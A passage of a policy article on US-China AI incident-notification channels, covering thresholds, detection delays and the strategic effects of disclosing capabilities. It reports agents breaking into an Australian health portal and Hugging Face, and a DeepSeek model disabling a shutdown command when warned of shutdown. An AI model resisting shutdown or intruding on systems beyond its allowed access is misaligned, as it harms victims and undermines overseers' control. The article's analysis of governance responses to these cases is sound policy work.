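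The report would omit how OpenAI trained the models, whether better ones exist, and any dangerous abilities that testers had contained. A government could also comply fully with its reporting duties while secretly conducting deliberate cyber operations. Incident notification is therefore poor evidence of a country's overall strength, which may be why governments that refuse inspections can accept it.

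How much the two governments disclose depends on the threshold they set. Paul Triolo suggests notification when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's rule would probably cover the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health data portal, but the threshold Chan expects might not, unless the intrusion did serious damage. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, but a victim may not know at first which has happened.

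OpenAI notified Australia late, even though Australia is an American ally. Companies may also take time to discover what their systems have done. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI says it found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If those agents had attacked a Chinese power company instead, Washington might have had nothing to tell Beijing until nine days after the attack began.

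Suppose country B finds an AI agent from country A's territory inside its power grid and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A sent it deliberately. If A then calls to say it was an accident, B learns almost nothing, since a government that had sent the agent would say the same. A call made before B found the agent would be much more convincing, because an attacker has little reason to expose an undiscovered operation.

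Suppose A gives such early warning after half of all accidents but after only 5 per cent of deliberate intrusions, and B initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 per cent. An early warning lowers B's estimate to about 2 per cent, but if B finds the agent without having heard from A, its estimate rises to about 32 per cent. An incident channel can therefore make silence more alarming. Governments that open one should tell each other how slowly their companies detect and report incidents, because the other side may otherwise mistake an ordinary delay for hostility.

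For a rival government to get a warning, the company has to notice the incident and tell its own government, which then has to tell the rival. Even if each of these three steps works 80 per cent of the time, the rival hears about only half of the incidents. Someone in the rival government must also answer. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade.

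China would face similar difficulties with its own companies. Chan says that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". In October an outside security team reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) quotes Tencent's reply that some agents had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior" during evaluations of other companies' models, and that there was no evidence of deliberate targeting. Outsiders found the incident before Tencent explained it, so a government that relies only on official notification may miss similar ones.

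### Shared terms without shared models

Some Chinese experts favour cooperation that requires little trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recommends that the two countries name contact points, agree on how to classify incidents and set emergency procedures. He thinks the countries need only acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. Officials could use the same terms for an escaped agent or a stolen model without exchanging model parameters.

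China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published by a national standards committee, already has terms for models that deceive evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the framework is guidance and gives outside evaluators no legal right to watch a model during training. Still, it recognizes the danger of runaway AI, which some officials dismissed as theoretical in 2024.

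Chinese evaluators have also published test results. Fangcun AI, a start-up that grew out of Tsinghua University, tested a DeepSeek model and found it safer than earlier versions. But when the evaluators warned the model of a shutdown without telling it how to respond, it sometimes disabled the shutdown command and kept working. Fangcun's chief executive, Xiaojian Li, said that DeepSeek puts much more effort into safety than before but does not announce it. By keeping quiet, DeepSeek may be giving up an easy way to reassure others.

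Governments can agree on terms more easily than on thresholds. Each side has to decide how well a model must perform on some test to be dangerous enough to report, and the United States has classified its thresholds for hacking. Asia Society therefore suggests that biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may be easier to start with, since neither government wants non-state actors to gain these abilities. China's framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse, and American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. Cyber operations are more sensitive because both governments conduct them.

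Beijing may still suspect a trap when Americans combine safety proposals with measures to preserve their lead. On 12 September, for example, Amodei called for companies to slow the most advanced AI development while the United States blocked chip sales to China and prevented the theft of models. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised "threat narratives" and vicious competition. Zhao reads this as a response to Amodei's framing, not as a position on slowing AI development. A proposal limited to shared terms would give Beijing less reason for suspicion, because both sides could use the terms regardless of who was ahead.

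### Did disclosure cause any of this?

MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point for the talks, and the American officials' own explanation supports them. The announcement explains Washington's change of policy much better than Beijing's. Xi had already appeared serious about an AI emergency channel when he met Biden in California in 2023, and the Chinese government had trade and other reasons to want a calmer relationship with Washington. By September, the attack on Hugging Face had given both governments another reason to discuss incidents. Nobody can say whether they would have agreed on a channel without Mythos.

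There is even less evidence that the disclosure gave the United States leverage. China agreed to import more coal and to keep working on mutual tariff cuts, but both governments presented these as trade measures. China did not publicly accept any limit on its AI models in return for American restraint. It may have made a private concession, or the United States may never have asked for one.

It is hard to show that announcing Mythos made China develop AI faster. Chinese companies released stronger models later in 2026, but they had begun competing long before the April announcement, and shortages of money and chips also affected their progress. To isolate the announcement's effect, researchers would need to know what Chinese laboratories planned to build before they heard of Mythos.

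The lack of an attack also does not show that the disclosure was safe. Suppose the yearly chance of a Chinese attack on American AI facilities was 2 per cent without the disclosure and 6 per cent with it. The chance of no attack between April and late November would then be about 99 per cent without the disclosure and 96 per cent with it. Eight months without an attack would be almost equally likely either way, even though the disclosure would have tripled the yearly risk.

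The cases researchers can study are also a biased sample, because they include only capabilities that someone disclosed or discovered. If either government has successfully hidden a powerful AI system, outsiders cannot compare the results of that secrecy with the results of Anthropic's announcement.
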